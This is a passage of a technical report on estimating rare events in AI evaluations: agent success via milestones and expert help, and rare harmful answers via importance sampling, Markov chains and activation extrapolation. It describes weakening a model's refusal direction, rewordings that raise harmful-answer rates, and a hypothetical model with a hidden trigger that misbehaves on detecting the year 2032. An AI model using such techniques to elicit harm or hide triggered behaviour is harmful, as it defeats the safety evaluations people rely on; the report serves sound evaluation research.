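Other evidence also suggests that tests of the parts can make an agent look too capable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that agents often fail a whole task despite getting most individual tool calls right or satisfying most of the constraints on a plan. This is partly because the success rates of individual calls multiply, so an agent that gets each of 20 calls right 95% of the time gets all of them right only 36% of the time. But the review also suggests that agents have trouble noticing and undoing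 early errors, so their chance of an error-free run falls faster than a constant error rate would predict.

### Scoring an expert's help

If the agent fails every trial of a milestone, its measured pass rate is zero, and so is the estimate for the whole task. In such cases, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible actions from the model and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and this repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of messages.

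The score depends on the position i of each choice. Choosing the action at position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i+1)).

| Position chosen | Factor | Expert's help in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.1 |

This factor comes from information theory. Suppose the expert sends a message identifying the chosen action. If the sender and receiver agree in advance that an option has probability q, an efficient code uses about −log₂(q) bits for it, so unlikely choices need longer messages. The factors 1/(i(i+1)) can serve as these probabilities because they add up to one over all positions i (each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so consecutive terms cancel). If the expert's choices take b bits in total, the corresponding success rate is 2⁻ᵇ.

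The length of the expert's message does not measure the agent's chance of choosing well without help. Suppose a task has 20 steps and every action the agent might sample is good, so the agent always succeeds. The expert picks the first option 20 times, at one bit each, so the estimated success rate is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Højmark and colleagues use a similar example to argue that no formula could convert bits into success rates. Adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task raises the number of bits by at least one but leaves the success rate almost unchanged. With enough such steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so the formula would have to convert the same number of bits into two very different success rates.

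They explain the error using importance sampling, the theory of correcting for samples drawn from an altered source. The correct factor is the probability that the unaided agent takes an action, divided by the probability that the guided agent takes it. This ratio is close to 1 when nearly every option is good, but expert best-of-N never gives a factor above 1/2.

The score can also be too high, so it is neither an upper bound nor a lower bound. If the first of 16 options is good and the other 15 are useless, the factor is still 1/2, although an unaided agent would choose well only about one time in 16. The method also can't represent a very hard step, because the smallest possible factor with 16 options is 1/272. If the agent finds the right action once in 10,000 tries, the list will usually contain no good option and the run will fail. If a good option does appear, the factor will be too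 high.

The method also takes a lot of work, since a 20-step run with 16 options per step may require the expert to read 320 proposed actions. Different experts may choose different actions, and the score has no confidence interval.

It isn't clear that experts can recognise progress reliably, either. Shen and colleagues asked a person with a software background to mark the first mistake in failed coding runs. They measured the agent's chance of success just before and after ten of the marked steps, and at five of them it did not fall. Four AI judges did no better, with no fall at 107 of the 162 steps they marked. The largest fall usually came at an unremarkable step, such as reading a file and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. This evidence is indirect, because choosing a promising action differs from finding a mistake afterwards, but both require a sense of which actions affect the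 outcome.

### The probability of one human-written solution

As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues took a complete solution written by a person, which they call a golden solution, and calculated the probability that the model would write it. The estimate is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the solution's actions, given the earlier text and the tools' outputs.

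The product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a solution is a lower bound on its success rate, if the tools would respond the same way again, because writing that solution is one way to succeed. The bound is usually extremely weak. If the solution has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a 90% probability, the product is about 10⁻²³. The agent might still succeed every time by writing slightly different commands or explaining its reasoning in other words. Since the calculation ignores all other solutions, a tiny result is not evidence that the agent is likely to fail.

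### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested milestones and expert help on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. In one task, the agent had to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. In another, it had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting each result. The researchers used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 for the other four.

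For each task, they ran 100 complete trials of up to 30 messages, 100 trials of each milestone, and three runs with an expert who chose among 16 options per step. They graded the complete trials in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the correct answer to every milestone in the right order, as the milestone method assumes. Outcome grading counted only the final answer.

| Task | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N |
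|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Debug a script | 30% | 40% | 36% (45%) | 5% |
| Run to the Moon | 20% | 25% | 18% (23%) | under 0.1% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 67% (75%) | 14% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 38% | 48% | 32% (40%) | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 77% (84%) | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 27% | 29% | 25% (33%) | 1.7% |
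| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method's 97.5% interval contained the rate from complete trials for nine of the ten tasks. The exception was the program-editing task, which had a single success. Under outcome grading, the interval contained the rate for only three of the ten tasks. For the other seven, the rate was above the upper limit, so the method underestimated how often the agent succeeds, which is the worse direction for an error in a safety decision.

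The rates from complete trials are uncertain, because each comes from only 100 trials. For the run to the Moon, the Collatz sequence and the Secret Santa puzzle, the gap above the upper limit is small enough to be chance. In the other four cases, it is too large to be chance. Even counting only those four, the limit failed in four cases out of ten, far more often than the expected rate of about one in 40.

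The two grading rules differ because agents often reached the right answer without following the expected path. This happened in about a third of the trials on the freon task. One agent solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone called for kilometres per hour. Another milestone had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still pass it one time in 12 by guessing. Sometimes an agent did the work but forgot to submit it or used the wrong format. A better grader could fix that last problem, but not the problem of routes that nobody had anticipated. These problems arose even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a natural order, which should have favoured the method.

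The expert method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks under both rules, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. The clearest case is repeated doubling, where the agent succeeded 96% of the time but the expert score was 0.4%, the result of eight steps at one bit each (2⁻⁸).

All of these tasks had success rates far above one in a million. At rates that low, milestone estimates would probably be less accurate, because any route to success that the milestones miss would make up more of the total. The data give weak support for this. On the program-editing task, outcome grading gave a rate 30 times the milestone estimate, but that figure is based on only three successes. On the other nine tasks, the two estimates differed by at most about a factor of two.

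### The Expert Completion Ratio

In July 2024 the same researchers proposed a replacement for expert best-of-N. It also samples several actions at each step, but the expert counts how many would make progress, then picks the best one and continues from there. If three of ten actions would make progress, the estimated pass rate for that step is about 30%. Multiplying the estimates for all the steps gives the Expert Completion Ratio.

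This removes the fixed penalty for easy steps. The researchers combined the counts with a very weak prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/50, so a step where all ten actions are good gets a pass rate of 99.8%. Twenty such steps give an estimate of 96%. A uniform prior would have given about 18%, and expert best-of-N one in a million.

The method depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that an agent always fails after taking an action the expert rejects. An agent may recover from a bad step, and more capable agents will probably recover more often, so this assumption makes the estimate too low. The second is that the path through the best action is typical of all the paths that made progress. It is probably easier than the others, which makes the estimate too high. Nobody knows in advance which error will be larger.

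On the same ten tasks, the new estimates were much closer to the real rates than the expert best-of-N scores were. For the debugging task, the estimate was 30%, the same as the rate under strict grading. But an evaluator could not have used the new estimates as upper bounds, because eight of the ten were below the measured rate under either grading rule. The estimate for the freon task was 24%, against 58% under strict grading and 91% under outcome grading.

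The method would also often estimate a success rate of zero when successes are rare. Suppose a task has six steps and one action in ten makes progress at each, so the success rate is one in a million. If the expert sees ten actions per step, there is a 65% chance that at least one is good. The chance of finding a good action at all six steps is only about 8%, and every other run gives an estimate of zero. With three runs per task, as in the experiment, the evaluator would report zero about 79% of the time. The average over many repetitions would still be correct under the method's assumptions. Simple counting has the same problem at low rates, but more severely.

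The researchers had planned to test the method on harder tasks, but their paper of September 2024 leaves it out.

### When milestones are a reasonable choice

In July 2024, the researchers advised against using milestones or either kind of expert score for critical decisions. They made an exception for a narrow range of tasks whose milestones leave little room for other approaches. For example, in a task from Phuong and colleagues, the agent sets up a Bitcoin wallet by downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The researchers found it hard to imagine another way to do this, and expected milestones to give more precise estimates than complete trials.

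Even here, an agent that can program could write a short script to calculate a Bitcoin address from a random number, without downloading any wallet software. An evaluator may not think of this in advance, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. The same researchers expected milestones to become less useful as tasks grew more complex.

Many tasks have no natural order of steps. An agent fixing several bugs can start with any of them, and an agent building a website can choose among many tools. Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define milestones for a task about a computer worm, because the steps depended on the behaviour of another language model.

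Puzzles with a fixed sequence of moves suit the method much better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between pegs. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so a random sample of steps was enough to estimate it. But multiplying a million per-step success rates magnifies small mistakes in measuring them. If nothing corrects the errors, an error rate of one in a million per step gives a 37% chance of a perfect run, while two in a million gives 14%.

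An evaluator could partly check a list of milestones against successful trials from a stronger agent or an easier version of the task. If 300 independent successes all pass through the listed milestones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of such successes that take another route. The bound may not hold for a weaker agent, whose rare successes may come mostly from lucky shortcuts that the stronger agent doesn't need.

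Some later evaluations use stages or human help without using them to estimate a success rate. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind reports counts, such as two of five stealth challenges solved, and concludes in one area of risk that no Gemini model reliably gets users through the "key bottleneck stages". In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on difficult workplace tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.83 with human-written hints. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), letting a person take over when needed raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on one level of software tasks from 6.7% to 66.7%. The gain was limited when agents had to ask for help themselves, because they seldom asked.

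These results measure how often an agent succeeds with help, so they don't depend on a formula for subtracting the effect of that help. If a developer is mainly concerned about a person working with an agent, the assisted success rate may be more relevant than the unassisted rate.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) still gives each stage a probability, but bases it on judgement. For each step of an attack, the estimator considers the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can solve consistently, then gives a minimum, a maximum and a best guess for how often attackers with access to that model would succeed. This method can provide estimates for steps that nobody can safely test. Multiplying these guesses would require the same assumptions about missing routes and hidden conditions as multiplying measured pass rates, and the guesses themselves may also be wrong.

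## Sampling from an altered model and correcting for the change

Milestones and expert help make success more common by changing the task or assisting the agent. An evaluator can instead change the model. If a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, a version with weakened safety training might do so in half of its tries. About 500 of every thousand answers from the altered version would then be harmful, and the evaluator could estimate the original model's rate by giving each of these a very small weight.

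This is importance sampling, which people in finance and manufacturing have long used to estimate rare events. It also works if the evaluator alters the source of prompts instead of the model, as Wu and Hilton did.

### The weight of a sample

Take one prompt, and let P(x) be the probability that the original model, the target, writes the answer x. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as harmful and 0 if not. The prompt's elicitation probability p is the total probability of all the harmful answers:

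p = Σ P(x) h(x)

The altered model, or proposal model, writes the same answer with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The sum is now an average over answers from the proposal model. To estimate it, the evaluator draws N answers from that model, gives each harmful answer the weight P(x)/Q(x), adds up the weights and divides by N. The weights are easy to compute, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities a model gives its tokens.

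Suppose the true rate p is one in a million and the proposal model makes every harmful answer 500,000 times more likely. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 500 of 1,000 samples are harmful, so the estimate is about 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁶. Its standard deviation is about 3% of the true rate. Counting harmful answers from the original model would take about a billion samples to be as precise.

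The estimate is unbiased under the support condition, which requires the proposal model to give nonzero probability to every harmful answer the target could write. Language models usually meet this condition because they give nearly every token some probability, unless the evaluator uses a sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens. However, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ also satisfies the condition, even though an answer that rare will never appear in the evaluator's samples.

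The ideal proposal model would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target:

Q*(x) = P(x) h(x) / p

Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can build this model directly because its formula contains the unknown p, so evaluators try to approximate it.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts, which correspond to two ways of falling short of the ideal:

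variance / p² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal model's answers that are harmful, and D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the proportions of its different harmful answers differ from the target's. A proposal model that often gives harmful answers can still be a poor one if D is large. Suppose the target has two equally likely harmful answers and half of the proposal model's answers are harmful. If the proposal model also gives both equally often, D is zero. If it gives one 99 times as often as the other, D is about 24, and the evaluator needs about 50 times as many samples for the same precision.

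### How Angell and colleagues build the altered model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal models by altering the target model. Earlier researchers had found that refusing is associated with a direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Weakening this direction makes refusals less common. A stronger change produces more harmful answers but also makes the proposal model match the target less closely, so Angell and colleagues limit the change in two ways.

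One is mixing. At each token, they combine the steered model's probabilities with the target's:

Q_mix = (1 − α) Q_steered + α P

Since Q_mix is never below αP, a single token can multiply the weight by at most 1/α. The mixture therefore meets the support condition, but the weights of long answers can still be large. With α = 0.1, the upper bound on the weight after 20 tokens is 10²⁰.

They also switch back to the target model after the first few tokens. Later tokens are sampled from the target itself, so they don't change the weight. This probably works well for refusals, because an answer that begins by complying is likely to keep complying.

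The researchers then have to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. They look for the settings that bring the proposal model closest to the ideal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(Q*(x)/Q(x)) over answers from the ideal model. Nobody can sample from the ideal model, so they draw k answers from proposal models with random settings and reweight those. The best settings are the ones with the lowest value of:

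L = −(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) ln Q(xᵢ)

The weight w(xᵢ) is the answer's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the random mixture of settings. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, favours settings that give high probability to the harmful answers in the sample, especially those the target is most likely to produce. Harmful answers missing from the sample don't affect the choice. Angell and colleagues use 10% of the requests to choose one set of settings for each target model, then use those settings for all the requests.

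### How well the estimates matched

The main test used the 313 harmful requests described earlier, from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The researchers calculated the reference rates from the 10,000 ordinary answers they had drawn from each model for each request. The table gives the results for all five models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
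|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

"Asked once" here means taking the model's single most probable answer.

Importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with the reference, which is the basis for the claim that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It was also tested on excessive agreement with the user and on making up facts, with 20 prompts for each. It was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for excessive agreement, the rarer of the two behaviours.

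The reference can't check rates far below 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 10,000 answers contain one harmful answer on average, and finding exactly one is compatible with any rate from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The researchers also excluded from the comparison every request whose reference sample contained no harmful answer. By the figures in the table, this removes about 228 of the 313 requests for Phi-4 and 257 for Olmo-3-7B. Counting is least useful for these requests, and another method would help most with them.

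Yet the paper reports much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on the request about making someone feel inferior. At that rate, checking the figure by sampling from Phi-4 directly would take 200 billion answers on average to see one harmful one. The estimate suggests that Phi-4 would almost never write the harmful answers that the proposal model found, but it is much weaker evidence about those the proposal model didn't find. For the same request, the reported estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero.

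Grading mistakes are another problem at these rates. A harmless answer that both models write about equally often has a weight close to 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by about 10⁻³, which is 1,000 times a true rate of 10⁻⁶.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 answers per estimate and got worse results. The table gives averages over five runs.

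| Kind of request | Reference rate | Share of harmful answers from the altered model | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% |

The errors range from 31% to 129%. Counting with the same number of answers would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. But the altered model was hardly more harmful than the target, and for two of the three kinds of request it was less harmful. This suggests that the method was poorly tuned, and Liu and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own. The result is better evidence that the tuning is difficult than that the method fails when tuned well.

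The best evidence at very low rates comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained their altered models instead of steering them. The training makes the rare event more likely and penalises the altered model for moving too far from the target model. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular token, such as a rare word fragment, somewhere in a short continuation. They could measure the true rates of these events without waiting for the token to appear. At each step of an ordinary run, they recorded the target model's probability for the token, and they added up these probabilities until the token appeared or the run ended. The average of this sum across runs is exactly the event's probability, and every run contributes to it.

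Importance sampling can work for probabilities as low as one in a billion. For 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in the small model GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. Even including training, the method took hundreds of times less compute than counting successes. However, the continuations were at most 50 tokens long, and the researchers knew exactly which token to train the model to make more likely. There is no equally clear training signal for "gives useful help with a crime".

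### Rewordings and unseen requests

When estimating the success rate for one request takes little compute, an evaluator can compare many wordings of it. For the rewording test described earlier, Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword the 313 requests, and it refused four of them. The table shows the results for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
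|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

The researchers confirmed that rewording makes a large difference by counting harmful answers directly. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers from the unaltered models using the original wording and 100 using the rewording with the highest estimated probability of a harmful answer. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

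This check doesn't confirm the size of the largest shifts, because those depend on the tiny estimates for the original wordings. Phi-4's rate for the request about making someone feel inferior appears to rise by a factor of 300 million, but if the original rate were 10⁻⁴, it would rise by a factor of only 15.

They also used the estimates to forecast the risk from requests they had not measured. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is then:

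1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the measured requests exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a measured group and treated the other 70% as new requests. The forecasts were close to the results for the new requests.

This test was fairly easy because nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so the "new" requests were mostly variants of measured ones. The rates in both groups apparently came from importance sampling. If so, the test would not detect an error common to both. The formula also assigns zero probability to rates above the highest one measured, although Jones and colleagues can forecast such rates with extreme value theory.

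### When the altered model misses a kind of answer

The most dangerous error in importance sampling has no visible warning signs. Suppose the target model openly complies with a harmful request with probability 10⁻⁶, and with probability 10⁻⁴ it begins with a disclaimer and then gives the harmful details anyway. Angell and colleagues show a real example of the second kind, in which Llama-3.1-8B warns that making a fake passport is illegal and then starts to list the steps.

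Now suppose that steering makes the model so compliant that it almost never writes a disclaimer. Half of its answers comply openly, and only one in ten million begins with a disclaimer and turns harmful. The true rate in the target is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has a 99.99% chance of seeing no harmful answer with a disclaimer. The estimate will then be about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low. If the open answers all have similar weights, the 95% confidence interval will be about 0.94 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.06 × 10⁻⁶.

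About one evaluator in 10,000 will see a harmful answer with a disclaimer. Its weight is 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁷, or 1,000, so this evaluator will estimate that the target gives a harmful answer every time. The estimate is still unbiased, which means only that its average over all evaluators is correct. Its true standard deviation is about 0.01, some 300,000 times what nearly every evaluator would calculate from their samples.

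Stopping when the calculated variance is small doesn't solve the problem. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, whatever the two distributions are, this test is likely to be passed by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that the observed weights can't show that the proposal model covers the harmful answers it hasn't produced. Another check is whether the weights of all samples, including harmless ones, average 1, as they should. In this example, missing the disclaimers would lower that average to about 0.9999, too small a change to notice.

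Sampling ordinary answers from the target is a better safeguard. About 30,000 would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer with a disclaimer, compared with 30 million from the proposal model. But ruling out a missed kind of answer that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ would take three million ordinary answers, as many as counting alone would take.

The evaluator can also toss a coin before each answer to choose between the target and the proposal model, and weight the answers accordingly. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single sample can't push the estimate to 100%. But with 1,000 samples, there would still be a 95% chance of missing the disclaimers.

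Importance sampling could give a true upper bound if someone proved that the proposal model makes every harmful answer at least a million times more likely than the target model does. The target's success rate would then be at most 10⁻⁶, even without any sampling, because the proposal model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But the proof would have to cover every harmful answer the target could write, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

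Liu and colleagues measured a milder version of this failure. They had a small model write stories and used a classifier to score each one's toxicity. They tuned the altered model from Angell and colleagues for stories scoring above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold without retuning.

| Threshold | Reference rate | Importance sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (tuned for this) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% too high |
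| 4.5 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% too low |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% too low |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 58% too low |

These errors are far smaller than a factor of a hundred, and the researchers created the mismatch on purpose. But an evaluator could accidentally create the same kind of mismatch by tuning an altered model on obvious examples of harm and then using it to estimate the overall rate of harm.

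### Methods that leave the model unchanged

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also sample from an altered distribution, but without building an altered model. They give every text x a score s(x) and aim to sample texts with probability proportional to:

P(x) × e^(λs(x))

When λ is zero, this is the target's own distribution. As λ increases, high-scoring texts become more common. Nobody can sample from the altered distribution directly, so the researchers use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends on the one before. At each step, they cut the current text at a random point and let the model write a new ending. If the score goes up, they keep the new text. If it goes down, they keep the new text with probability e^(−λ × drop); otherwise they return to the old one. After enough steps, the texts in the chain follow the altered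 distribution.

The method runs chains at several values of λ and combines the results to recover the original probabilities. P(x) cancels out of the weights, so the method needs only the texts and their scores. An outside evaluator could use it without access to the model's internal workings or token probabilities.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on simple children's stories, to estimate how often the model wrote text that was very hard to read. With about the same number of tokens, the chains could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. The researchers also found a kind of unreadable text that few people would have predicted, in which the model repeated "ru" dozens of times in the middle of a name. The model gave this text a fairly high probability. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates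 for the rarest text by almost 100%, so the researchers trusted only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

A chain can also miss rare texts entirely. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, giving it somewhat more compute than their own method used.

| True rate | Estimate from Markov chains | Estimate from a trained proposal model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
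| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

They didn't tune the chains for each event, so a specialist might do better. But they note that chains can miss an event even when they pass the standard tests for convergence. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to the rare event. Readability works well. For an event that either happens or doesn't, someone has to design a suitable score, and a score that leaves out one kind of harmful answer will lead the chains away from it.

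Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues use, draws every token from the target. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause it sorts the partial answers into groups, copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. It then divides each group's total probability among its remaining answers, which keeps the final estimate unbiased for any grouping, though the grouping affects the variance. On a story prompt with a rate of about 10⁻⁵, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as counting, while random groups were about five times less efficient.

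The evaluator can reuse the same samples after changing the definition of harm. In the test with lower thresholds, the best versions stayed within about 3% of the reference. But the efficiency gain is small compared with what a well-matched altered model can offer.

### What changes in a long agent trial

Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but lacked the computing power to try them. In both cases, the weight is a product over everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

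That product becomes a serious problem in long trials. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives conditions under which an accurate estimate requires roughly e^K samples, where K is the KL divergence between the distribution of interest and the proposal. For an agent, the distribution of interest is the ideal one, which contains only successful trials, in their natural proportions. If the evaluator doesn't alter the agent, K is ln(1/p) and e^K is 1/p, the average number of trials it takes to see one success by counting.

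The divergence K adds up over tokens. If a proposal model diverges from the ideal by an average of 0.01 per token, K is 5 after 500 tokens, and about 150 samples are enough. After 5,000 tokens K is 50, and the evaluator needs about 5 × 10²¹ samples. For a success rate of one in a million, using the altered agent takes more samples than counting successes directly after about 1,400 tokens, which an agent working on the server task could easily write in its first few steps. Switching back to the target early limits the growth of the weights, but changing only the first few tokens is unlikely to make a task of several hours much easier.

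The evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities of tool outputs to calculate the weight. A website or program responds to a given command with the same probabilities whichever model sent it, so these cancel out. However, altering the model doesn't make rare responses more common. If the server task works only on the one day in 100 when a hosting company's identity checks are down, the altered agent still has to wait for such a day.

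Steering weakens refusals, but it doesn't give an agent the skills to rent a server. When success is rare because the task is difficult, the proposal model would have to be more capable than the target, perhaps after extra training on similar tasks. It would also have to succeed in ways that the target might plausibly stumble on. If it solves the task with a script that the target would almost never write, its successes will have tiny weights, and the estimate will miss the clumsier ways the target sometimes succeeds.

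Steering also requires the model's weights, and computing the correction requires the target's probability for every token. Developers have both, but a company that sells access to a model may give outside evaluators only the model's answers. The Markov chains of Dorman and colleagues don't need this access, but applying them to an agent would mean cutting a trial partway through at each step and continuing from there. The evaluator would have to restore the agent's files and running programs to that point every time, which Shen and colleagues could not always do.

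## Estimating rare outputs from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling works only if the altered model, or the altered source of prompts, produces some examples of the rare event. For some events, no practical search will find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen output. But the output bits behave like fair coin tosses, so we can easily estimate that a random text would give that output about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries.

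Dangerous behaviour could be just as hard to find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the first 40 bits of this function's output for the prompt are all zero, which happens for about one prompt in a trillion. An evaluator would need to try about a trillion prompts to find one, but someone who could see the check inside the model could work out the rate without trying any. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a simpler example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An evaluator who doesn't know about this trigger may never write a prompt that sets it off.

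A language model turns a prompt into activations and transforms them layer by layer. It then uses the final activations to score every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the most probable one. The final activations that give a particular token the highest score form a region in the space of possible activations. An evaluator can record the activations for ordinary prompts, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region, even if none of the recorded activations do. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

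### A benchmark for the two approaches

Wu and Hilton compared activation extrapolation with searching for prompts. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight sources of random prompts. One source strings together English words in random order, another produces hexadecimal digits, and a third starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation. Each prompt is about 20 to 35 tokens long.

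The rare event is that one particular token gets the highest score. For each model and source, the researchers chose up to 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times (2¹⁶), so simple counting would nearly always give zero. The reference rates came from 4.3 billion runs (2³²), in which an event with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times.

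Both search methods apply importance sampling to the prompts. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position in the prompt. It draws 256 prompts and calculates the gradient of the target token's score. This approximates how much the score would rise if a given token stood at a given position. Tokens that raise the score become more common:

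new probability ∝ original probability × e^(s/T)

Here s is the token's average effect on the score, and T controls how strong the change is. The method draws another 256 prompts from the new distribution, updates the effects, and continues for 256 rounds. Its estimate is the average of the weighted results over all rounds.

ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can't favor prompts whose last two tokens match, for example. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, and it uses a Markov chain, as Dorman and colleagues do, but the chain moves through prompts by replacing one token at a time. MHIS uses the gradient to propose replacements, then accepts or rejects each one so that prompts with a high target score come up more often.

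### Turning n samples into n²

Wu and Hilton's main activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need a prompt that produces the target token. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activations, which are 512 numbers for each prompt.
2. Rescale the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated. Statisticians call this whitening.
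3. Find the shortest move away from the average activation that would make the target token win, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part *a* along this direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine the *a* from every prompt with the *b* from every prompt, and report the share of these combinations in which the target token wins.

With 65,536 prompts, the last step gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. For each *b*, the values of *a* that produce the target token form a single interval, so the computer can sort the values of *a* and count how many fall inside it instead of checking each activation.

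The gain is largest when *a* and *b* contribute equally to the event. In a simplified case where both follow bell curves, QLD then needs about 1/√p samples to detect an event with rate p, compared with 1/p for counting. For a rate of one in a million, QLD would need about a thousand samples instead of a million. If the event depends on *a* alone, the new combinations add no information.

The last step treats *a* and *b* as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose that for 999 prompts in 1,000, *a* and *b* are both zero. For the remaining prompt, each is either +10 or −10, as if decided by separate coin tosses. The two are uncorrelated, since a high *a* comes with a low *b* as often as with a high one. If the model outputs the target token only when both are +10, the token's true rate is one in 4,000. But *a* and *b* are each +10 for one prompt in 2,000, so QLD would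 multiply those rates and estimate one in four million, a thousand times too low. If high values of *a* made high values of *b* less likely, the estimate would be too high.

Wu and Hilton found signs that this assumption limits the method. When they gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but then levelled off below that of the search methods. If too few samples had been the only problem, the errors would have kept shrinking.

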